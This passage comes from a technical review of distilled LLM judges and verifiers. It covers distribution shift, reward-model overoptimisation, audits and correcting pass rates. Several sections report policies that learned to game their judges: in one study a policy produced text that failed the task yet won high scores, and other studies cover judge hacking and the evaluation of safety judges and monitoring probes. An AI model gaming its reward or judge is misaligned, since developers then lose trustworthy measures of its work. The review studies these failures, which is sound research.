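Nobody can calculate the sum directly without knowing the accuracies. Mazzetto and colleagues' method avoids this by starting with the latest example and repeatedly doubling the amount of data until the rates of agreement change by more than chance would explain. They tested it on 20,000 simulated examples with three labellers, two right 90% of the time and one right 60% of the time, and twice changed which labeller was the weak one. The method switched to recent data after each change, but only once it had enough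 new examples to detect the difference. When used to spot rallies in a tennis broadcast, it was about as accurate as using the best fixed amount of data, which a developer could not have identified without gold labels.

Like Weaver, the method assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, so it will overestimate their accuracy if a new model makes a kind of mistake that they all miss. Updating the ensemble doesn't improve the student until the developer relabels some data and retrains the student. But it does make comparing the two more useful, because a student and an ensemble that both rely on the old estimates can agree closely while both are out of date.

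### Testing judges on newer models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how trained judges perform on answers from newer models and on new questions. They had nine models answer about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, 20 times each. The models fell into two clear groups. The weaker, mostly older ones, such as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were right 17–26% of the time, and the stronger ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, 42–50%.

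Each test item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same problem, and the judge has to pick the correct one. Both answers come from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The weak and strong sets cover the same questions.

The team trained three judges, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o was the teacher and wrote several explanations and verdicts for each pair. The known answers to the problems then separated its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. The team compared three training methods:

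- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the judge to reproduce GPT-4o's correct outputs.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains it to favour a correct output over an incorrect one.
- **SFT+DPO** adds the two losses together.

A judge scores a point only if it picks the correct answer in both possible orders, so guessing at random would score 25%. These are the results on questions that were not in the training data:

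| Judge | Training | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% | | |
| | SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 0.3 |
| | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 7.0 |
| | SFT+DPO | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% | | |
| | SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% | 2.0 |
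| | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 4.3 |
| | SFT+DPO | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 7.6 |
| Mistral 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% | | |
| | SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 1.1 |
| | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 4.4 |
| | SFT+DPO | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 5.9 |

Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points and by 3.6 on average. Untrained judges did worse by almost as much, 3.5 points on average. Singh and colleagues conclude that the trained judges are not future-proof, but most of the drop could be because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot.

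Retraining gives better evidence of shift, because it compares two judges on the same test. Training on strong models' answers instead of weak models' answers raised accuracy on strong models' answers in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average and 7.6 at most. The paper's text attributes the largest gain to the 24B judge with DPO, but in its raw scores the largest gain is for Ministral 8B with SFT+DPO. The retrained judges lost only 1.1 points on average on weak models' answers. Training on strong models' answers therefore helped mainly with judging similar answers, rather than answers in general.

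Singh and colleagues also tried an update that needs less compute, in which they took the judges trained with DPO on weak answers and trained them a little further on strong ones. They describe this as a more balanced way to adapt, but on strong answers it gained only 3.3 points for the Llama judge, 0.7 for the 24B judge and nothing for Ministral. Training from scratch on strong answers gained at least 4.3 points for each. The extra training was shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

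The subject of the questions also matters. The team repeated the main tests with the Ministral and Mistral judges on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields and depends more on knowledge. Scores fell by at most 1.8 points when the judges moved to stronger models' answers, and retraining raised them by between 1.3 and 4.4 points.

### New questions

New questions caused a larger problem than new models. Singh and colleagues tested each maths judge on fresh answers from the same group of models, some to questions in the judge's training data and some to questions it had never seen. The judges scored an average of 4.9 points lower on the unseen questions, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 81.3% to 71.1%. Untrained judges scored only 0.3 points lower, so the unseen questions were hardly any more difficult. The trained judges had learned something specific to their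 training questions, perhaps the answers.

The most accurate judges had the largest gaps. The 24B judge lost 8.0 points for weak answers and 9.4 for strong ones when trained with DPO, but only 4.7 and 2.4 when trained with SFT. Testing a student on new answers to questions from its training data will therefore overestimate its accuracy, perhaps most for the student that scores highest. The reported accuracies of Weaver's student could also be several points too high if the team did not split its data by question.

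These judges were trained only on GPT-4o verdicts that matched the gold labels, so the study shows the effect of shift without the effect of noisy labels. A student trained on unfiltered pseudo-labels has both problems and would probably do worse. The results also don't show how much of the student's total error GPT-4o would have shared. Even the strong group solved at most half of the problems, so the study doesn't cover the far more capable models that developers use now.

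### Students that learned one task

Singh and colleagues kept the task the same throughout. Earlier work suggests that students do much worse when the task itself changes. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four small judges from 2023 and 2024 on each other's test sets and on several outside benchmarks. One was JudgeLM, a 7B model trained on GPT-4's verdicts about pairs of answers:

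| Test | JudgeLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's own test set | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| Another judge's test set, with human labels | 68.2% | 75.8% |
| Conversations with several turns | 48.7% | 66.9% |
| Picking the safer response | 82.5% | 98.8% |
| LLMBar, ordinary pairs | 62.0% | 93.5% |
| LLMBar, pairs where the worse answer looks better | 23–47% | 64–77% |

JudgeLM nearly matched GPT-4 on its own test set, but GPT-4 also labeled that set, so the result partly measures how closely JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4. On the misleading LLMBar pairs, it did worse than guessing on all four versions of the test. Like *RM-Distiller*'s preference-only student, it seems to have learned to prefer answers that look good.

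Changing the form of the verdict was just as damaging. Prometheus, a 13B judge trained to grade single answers, had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades on its own test set, higher than GPT-4's 0.74. But it was right only 24.6% of the time when asked to choose between two answers on JudgeLM's test set. Its accuracy rose to 54.2% when it graded each answer separately and the grades were compared, still far below GPT-4's.

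Huang and colleagues argue that training turns such a judge into a classifier for one task. To test this, they trained three models on JudgeLM's data: a 7B language model that wrote out its verdict, the same model with a classification layer, and DeBERTa, an older type of model about a twentieth of the size. The models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set. Their verdicts matched each other much more closely than they matched GPT-4's, with F1 scores of 83–85 against 64–65. The three students had apparently learned the same patterns from the data, and those patterns only partly reproduced how GPT-4 judges.

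The judges had also become worse at following instructions. Asking two of them to judge only one quality, such as factual accuracy, produced about the same performance as their original general prompt. This is a serious limitation if standards change, because a developer can give a large prompted judge a new definition of "correct" in one sentence but may have to relabel data and retrain the student.

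These judges started from models that are now several generations old, and the best evidence on newer ones is mixed. Singh and colleagues' judges lost several points on new questions but did not collapse, which fits Huang and colleagues' account, since the task stayed the same. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a more positive result. The team calibrated a judge-based reward once, on answers from four models including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, then froze it and used it to train a different model, Qwen3 1.7B. They compared the reward with the answer key for all 25,600 answers in each run. The reward's probabilities stayed close to the true accuracy throughout, and its average never rose above that accuracy.

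So a verifier can stay calibrated when the model changes. However, that test involved one small policy and tasks with known answers, and it does not show that a student trained to copy a teacher's verdicts would do as well.

### Safety judges

Safety judges decide whether a model's output is harmful, and developers often use them to measure how well a chatbot resists misuse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four of these judges against 6,642 human labels. Other researchers had reported good agreement between such judges and people, but only on fixed test sets. The new test varied which of four models wrote the output, how the request tried to get past the model's safeguards, and the kind of harm involved.

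On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would score 50%, the judges were right less than 60% of the time on average. Accuracy depended on the combination of changes. For example, outputs from one type of request were among the hardest to judge for one model but easier for another. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of each change separately and add them up.

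The near-chance figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, because the test left out most of the easy cases. The team had people label only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, since labelling the many obvious refusals would have used up the labelling budget. People considered only about 22% of the flagged outputs harmful, so that judge was usually wrong on this data.

The judges' shared mistakes are more worrying for distillation. On some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. Averaging their scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings either. A student trained on these four judges as an ensemble could match it perfectly on such requests and still be wrong on most of them. Teacher error is also a concern for the small safety classifiers described earlier, because their teacher, Llama Guard 3, was one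 of the four judges.

### Longer inputs in a deployed system

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a system in use. It describes probes, small classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the internal activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already produces while processing a prompt, so they add very little computation. Probes trained on short prompts did not work reliably on long ones.

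Averaging is one reason a probe can miss suspicious text in long prompts. Suppose a probe scores each token and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. It gives 20 suspicious tokens a score of 5 each and every other token −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens are in a prompt of 10,000, the average is −0.99, so the probe doesn't flag it. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage instead, which gives 5 in both cases.

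The new designs handled long prompts better, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other kinds of unfamiliar input. Training on long prompts would also have worked, but the training would have cost more than ten times as much. The team only partly fixed the probes' problems with multi-turn conversations and attempts to bypass Gemini's safeguards. Their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

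Probes are only an analogy for distilled students that read text, because probes read activations and learn from labelled examples. But a student that reads text can also fail on long inputs, sometimes simply because they exceed its length limit. The DeBERTa model that Huang and colleagues trained could read at most 512 tokens. It kept up with the 7B models on three of the four test sets, but on the fourth, where many inputs were probably over 512 tokens, it scored 31.7% and they scored about 47%.

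## What happens when a model is selected or trained against the student?

Accuracy counts every answer equally, but a developer who selects answers by the student's score uses only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a student misjudges one answer in 100, giving a wrong answer the highest score. Its accuracy is 99%, but best-of-100 selection returns the wrong answer. Training a policy against the student has a similar effect, because the policy learns to produce more of the answers that the student overrates.

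### A small rise in false positives

A verifier checks 100 answers, of which 10 are correct, and accepts 90% of the correct ones. The table shows what happens if its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3%.

| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy on all 100 answers | 98.1% | 96.3% |
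| Chance that an accepted answer is correct | 91% | 77% |

Accuracy falls by less than 2 points, because the verifier still rejects 97% of the wrong answers. But wrong answers are nine times as common as correct ones, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 9% to 23%. If the second verifier were a student of the first, it would retain 98% of its teacher's accuracy.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for how this affects selection. A developer generates $N$ answers and submits a random one of those that the verifier accepts. If a share $p$ of answers are correct, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and $f$ of wrong ones, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

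$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = tp, \quad s = tp + f(1-p)$$

The fraction $a/s$ is the chance that an accepted answer is correct, and the bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. Generating more answers raises only the bracket, so the success rate can never exceed $a/s$. For the two verifiers above, the formula gives:

| Answers generated | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 3% |
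|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 59% | 55% |
| 100 | 91% | 77% |

The extra false positives lower the score by 4 points with 10 answers and by 14 points with 100, so a developer who tests a student only on small sets of answers will underestimate the damage on larger ones.

On harder questions, where perhaps only 1% of answers are correct, the limits drop to 48% and 23%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that an answer the verifier accepts into the training data only after many failed attempts is more likely to be a false positive. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers found more false positives among problems that had needed more attempts. LLM judges doing the same check underestimated the verifier's errors, so a second judge may not be a good way to audit a student.

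Asking the same verifier several times may not help either, because its verdicts on one answer are not independent. If it accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three verdicts will accept it about 65% of the time.

### Selection with an unreliable verifier

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured the damage by deliberately making a perfect verifier worse. A small language model answered each GSM8K problem 32 times, and the verifier chose among its answers:

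| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% |
| Majority voting | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |

A verifier that was right 90% of the time lost 43% of the improvement a perfect one achieved. One that was right 70% of the time did much worse than majority voting. Superficial features can also mislead small verifiers. In this experiment, a verifier that checked only an answer's format did no better than picking at random.

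The verdicts were flipped at random, but a student's mistakes are often concentrated, so it may accept nearly every wrong answer to some questions and none to others.

Older results show the same limit without any deliberate damage. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), majority voting and selection with a reward model both stopped improving before 100 samples, even though the samples included a correct answer to nearly every problem.

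### How a score can rise while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as answers are optimized more strongly against a reward model. Their study is in effect a distillation experiment. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers in place of human judges. Students with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90% of these labels, and the rest served as a test set. The researchers then used each student for best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

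One reason for a gap between the two scores is plain noise. Suppose a student's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. Answers with very high scores are then partly good and partly lucky. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with variances $V_q$ and $V_e$, then on average

$$\text{quality above average} = \text{score above average} \times \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e}$$

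If the error and the quality have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, the answer is expected to be 3.2 points better. This kind of error makes selection less effective, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

True quality falls only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues mainly blame distribution shift. A pattern that predicted quality in the student's training data may stop predicting it as the policy changes.

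To measure how far a policy has moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its outputs and those of the original policy, and defined the distance $d$ as its square root. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$ is about 1.9 for 100 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. The true reward, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

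The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon overoptimisation reverses the gain. Both depend on the student and the method, so their values differ between the two formulas. For best-of-N selection, the true reward reaches its maximum of $\alpha^2/4\beta$ at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The true reward peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers. Beyond that point, generating more answers makes the chosen one worse, and by $d = 4$ the whole gain is gone. A more robust student with half the $\beta$ has a peak twice as high, at $d = 4$. Reaching it would take about 24 million answers, so in practice nobody would see the decline.

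The team chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N before it reached the same gain, and also before it overoptimised. A safe distance for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

### Larger students and more labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the student grew, so with larger students the true reward peaked higher and after more optimisation. An accuracy test may not reveal this disadvantage of shrinking a student.

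More labels helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, students of every size did barely better than chance. Above it, larger students generally improved faster. Using four times as much data clearly improved the true reward, but training for four passes over the same data made no difference to it. There was also weak evidence that students with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, whatever their size.

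Two other results are less intuitive:

- **A larger policy did not overoptimise more.** A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. The team tested only these two sizes.
- **Penalising distance did not help.** Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Here it had the same effect as stopping early, with no improvement in true reward at a given distance. Coste and colleagues did find a small penalty useful in combination with cautious ways of scoring with an ensemble, and Gao and colleagues warn that their own result may depend on the training settings.

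These experiments used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated them with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and students of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also answered a question that the earlier study had left open, which is how the peak depends on the amount of training data. For $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$ from the original policy, they proved that the best possible gain grows roughly as

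$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

This is because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the student has no information about the rest. It can at best identify the best answer among those covered. If quality is normally distributed, the expected maximum quality of $M$ random answers grows very slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$.

The experiments fit this well. The team trained students on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each for best-of-N selection with up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true reward. For the smallest students, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for these students do not clearly favor the square root. For the larger students, the square root fit better than $\log M$. The overall trend held when noise changed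 a third of the labels.

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling work by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The theory also suggests that a developer can let the divergence grow in line with $\log M$. For best-of-N selection the divergence is roughly $\log N - 1$, so twice as many labels should support about twice as many candidate answers.

Aouad and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to existing answers with high scores. They did not train any policies, so their results don't cover a policy that learns to write entirely new answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that overoptimisation is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

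### Small judges that train policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment with judges, to find out whether a judge that reasons before it gives a score is safer to train against. It had four stages:

1. The teacher, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 training examples.
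2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to judge. Some learned only the teacher's scores. Others also learned its written reasoning, then had a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its scores.
3. Each judge provided the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The teacher scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

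The table compares several of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement with the teacher and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column shows whether the policies ended up scoring well with the student but poorly with the teacher.

| Judge | Agreement with teacher | Overoptimisation by the teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Yes |
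| 14B, score only, given the teacher's criteria for each instruction | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, without learning the teacher's | 85.1 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, without learning the teacher's | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, teacher's reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, teacher's reasoning | 89.3 | No |

All the policies trained against score-only judges overoptimised. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the student while their scores from the teacher fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak teacher score, as in Gao and colleagues' study, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent overoptimisation. Neither did penalties for moving away from the original policy, at any of the four strengths tested.

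Agreement with the teacher poorly predicted which judges were safe. The 14B score-only judge agreed with the teacher slightly more than the 4B judge that had learned the teacher's reasoning, yet only the policies trained against the 14B judge overoptimised. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on answers that other models had written before training began, so this measure could not show how a judge would respond to the unusual outputs a policy finds during training.

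Policies did better when the judge reasoned at greater length. The 8B judge normally wrote about 980 tokens per answer. Training it on reasoning of about 40 tokens made the policies trained against it overoptimise more. With about 200 tokens the policies were better, but on average still not as good as with the full reasoning. The smallest judge, at 1.7B, did not prevent overoptimisation even with reasoning, though the decline was less severe.

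This result is weaker evidence for distilling reasoning than it first appears. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the successful policies and found that it had learned to produce text that failed to do the task but still got high scores from judges. The teacher also gave these outputs high scores, even after the team rewrote the teacher's instructions to catch them.

The outputs also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing half of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to Gemini 2.0 Flash in 89.6% of comparisons. The much more capable Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% on the same test. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%, but another policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 86.2%.

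The student's errors and the teacher's errors therefore need different safeguards. A student that follows its teacher closely on new outputs gives the policy less to exploit, but the policy can still exploit weaknesses that the student and teacher share. When this happens, the teacher's scores keep rising, and only people or an exact check can reveal the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that policies can also exploit judges that grade maths answers without having been trained to do so, and that the outputs that fooled these judges were ordinary wrong solutions.

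Running a reasoning judge also uses up much of the compute that distillation saves. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge.

### Rescoring new outputs during training

A developer can also update the student while the policy trains, by having the teacher score some of the policy's latest outputs and training the student on those scores. If the policy has found a kind of output that the student overrates but the teacher does not, the updated student should stop rewarding it.

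Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The improvement over a single round is $\beta d \log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also found diminishing returns in simulations with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust approach, though it gave the policy less freedom to improve.

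Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach with a distilled student in *ROBOALIGN-R1*. Their policy generates video of what will happen when a robot carries out an instruction, such as closing a drawer. The teacher is an 8-billion-parameter judge that they trained on 10,000 annotated videos. It writes out its reasoning and then scores six qualities, including whether the robot succeeds and whether the physics is plausible. The student predicts the six scores directly from eight frames and the instruction.

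| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 98 million |
| Time per video | About 2.8 seconds | About 0.02 seconds |
| Time to score 16 videos at each of 1,000 training steps | 3 to 13 hours | About 5 minutes |

The student's scores have a correlation of 0.88 with the teacher's, but this may overstate how good the student is. A version of the student that saw the instruction without the video still reached 0.52, presumably because some instructions are harder to carry out than others. Knowing which instructions are harder doesn't help train the policy, because the training method compares several videos made for the same instruction, and the text-only student would give them all the same score. A better test would measure the correlation separately for each instruction.

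The teacher periodically scores new videos from the policy during training, and the student trains on those scores. This can take little time. If the teacher scored 16 videos after every 50 steps, it would need about 15 minutes over 1,000 steps, plus the time to retrain the student.

Wu and colleagues compared this with distilling the student once and leaving it unchanged:

| | Student distilled once | Student updated during training |
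|---|---|---|
| Total score from the teacher (out of 10) | 8.09 | 8.52 |
| Manipulation success (out of 2) | 1.58 | 1.72 |
| Perceptual difference from real video (lower is better) | 0.176 | 0.173 |

Updating the student improved all three measures, but the teacher produced the first two, so these mainly show that the policy got better at scoring well with the teacher. The third does not depend on the teacher, and its improvement is much smaller than the reported standard deviation of about 0.013. In a small blinded study, people preferred RoboAlign-R1's videos to those of three other systems in 59–67% of comparisons. The study did not compare them with videos from the version whose student stayed fixed, so it isn't clear whether people would notice the benefit of updating.

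The teacher also makes mistakes. On 50 videos with human scores, it ordered 87.6% of pairs the same way people did. Rescoring with the teacher cannot correct its mistakes, so a developer also needs people to score some of the policy's latest videos.

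## How can a student in use be checked, backed up and retrained?

A student that was accurate at launch can become less accurate as its inputs change, and its scores may not show the decline. The simplest check is an audit, in which the developer has the teacher rescore a random sample of the answers the student has scored.

### How large an audit has to be

Suppose the student agreed with its teacher on 95% of answers at launch, and the developer wants to know if that figure drops to 90%. With false alarms in at most 5% of audits and an 80% chance of catching the drop, the sample needs about 150 answers:

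$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.95\times 0.05} + 0.842\sqrt{0.90\times 0.10}}{0.95-0.90}\right)^2 \approx 150$$

The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.842 sets the chance of detection. In 150 answers, the expected number of disagreements is 7 or 8 if nothing has changed and 15 if agreement has dropped to 90%. Disagreements come in whole numbers, so the real rates differ a little from the targets. An alarm set at 13 or more disagreements goes off in 4% of audits when nothing has changed and catches the drop 75% of the time. At 12 or more, the rates are 7% and 83%.

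Detecting smaller changes takes far larger samples, such as about 820 answers for a drop from 95% to 93%. A weekly audit with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise two or three false alarms a year, so it makes sense to repeat any audit that raises an alarm on a fresh sample before retraining. If the student selects answers or trains a policy, the developer should also sample from the highest-scoring answers, because a sample of all answers will contain few of them.

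Agreement with the teacher can stay at 95% while both models get worse, so part of the sample needs gold labels too. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o mini judge in service failed almost completely at checking a system that turns questions into database queries. The judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.04, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When someone outside the original pair of labellers relabelled a sample, the kappa between people was 0.85, so the task was not too ambiguous to judge.

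For this reason, *SAGE* defines its student's target as agreement with people, at a kappa of at least 0.7. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tests its judge on a gold-labelled set after every modification. It uses the same measure of agreement for the judge as for human experts, to show whether the judge disagrees with experts more than they disagree with each other. But a fixed gold set gradually becomes less useful, because developers keep changes that happen to do well on it and because live inputs become less like it. Adding gold labels from each new audit helps with both problems.

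### Correcting a pass rate

Developers often use a student to estimate a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. The share that the student accepts can be wrong no matter how many answers it scores, because the number of incorrect answers it accepts seldom equals the number of correct answers it rejects.

Suppose 60% of answers are correct. The student accepts 90% of the correct ones, which is its sensitivity, and rejects 80% of the incorrect ones, which is its specificity. It then accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of all answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing this calculation with a formula from 1978:

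$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.62 + 0.8 - 1}{0.9 + 0.8 - 1} = 0.60$$

The correction is small here, but the same student would measure a true rate of 20% as 34% and a true rate of 90% as 83%. Uncorrected pass rates also understate differences between models. If one model is 10 points better than another, their pass rates as measured by this student will differ by only 7 points.

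The developer has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from gold labels, which adds uncertainty. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect gold-labelled answers, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points, even if the student scores millions of answers. Having experts label 200 random answers, without using the student, gives almost the same margin.

This correction removes the bias but doesn't always reduce the number of expert labels needed. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, it must be right more than 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can beat one made from the experts' labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' responses. None was accurate enough there, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

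### When the share of correct answers changes

Gold labels usually come from an earlier set of answers, and the share of correct answers may have changed since. Lee and colleagues compared five estimates to find out which ones survive this. Take the same student and a gold-labelled set in which half of the answers are correct. Only 20% of the new answers are correct, and the student accepts 34% of them. The estimates come out as follows:

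| Method | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the student's pass rate | 34% | The student's errors cancel out |
| Use the share correct in the gold-labelled set | 50% | The share of correct answers has not changed |
| Subtract the student's average error on the gold-labelled set | 29% | The average error has not changed |
| Count each verdict by how often it was right on the gold-labelled set | 35% | Accepted and rejected answers are correct as often as before |
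| Correct for sensitivity and specificity | 20% | Sensitivity and specificity have not changed |

Only the last method, the correction for sensitivity and specificity, gives the right answer. It was also the only one that stayed unbiased in simulations where Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the gold-labelled set from 25% to 75%. The third method is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a popular way to combine a few gold labels with many model verdicts.

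That method still fails if the student's error rates change, as they may when a newer model writes the answers. If specificity drops from 0.8 to 0.7 and 60% of answers are still correct, the student accepts 66%, and a correction based on the old specificity still puts the share of correct answers at 66%. The safest option is to collect gold labels for a random sample of current answers. The third and fourth methods then also work, and they can be more precise.

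Even the estimated error rates may be far off when there are few gold labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the error rates and the true rate together, and keep the error rates within a range that the gold labels make plausible. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. They assume that the gold-labelled answers and the rest come from the same model.

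### How many gold labels can a student save?

If the gold labels come from a random sample of current answers, there is a limit to how much the student's verdicts can add. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the student's verdicts and the gold labels. With unlimited verdicts from the student, the best possible method needs

$$\frac{\text{gold labels needed with the student}}{\text{gold labels needed without it}} = 1-\rho^2$$

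For the student above, with 60% of answers correct, $\rho^2$ is 0.50, so the student can halve the number of gold labels needed. The correction for sensitivity and specificity saved no labels in the same situation because it does not use the share of correct answers in the gold sample, which is also why it stays valid when that share changes.

It is hard to save more than half of the gold labels when evaluating the most capable models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half. A small student scoring a new frontier model's answers is likely to be no more accurate than that model. For example, a student that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of incorrect ones can save at most 39% of the labels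 when it evaluates a model that is right 90% of the time. In the paper's experiments, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

### Passing on uncertain cases

Auditing estimates how many mistakes a student makes but doesn't correct them. Escalation can correct some by passing uncertain cases to a stronger model or a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation with JEV, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6, and typically answers in 0.15 seconds.

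JEV judges each pair of answers in both orders, and Li and colleagues average the two results. Suppose it gives answer A a probability of 0.94 when A comes first and 0.80 when A comes second. With a threshold of 0.9, the average of 0.87 is too low to accept, so GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and GPT-6's verdict is final.

The table shows results on four sets of pairs that the team had not used to choose the thresholds. JudgeBench and PPE pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, in subjects such as maths, coding and science.

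| Test set | JEV alone | JEV with escalation | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
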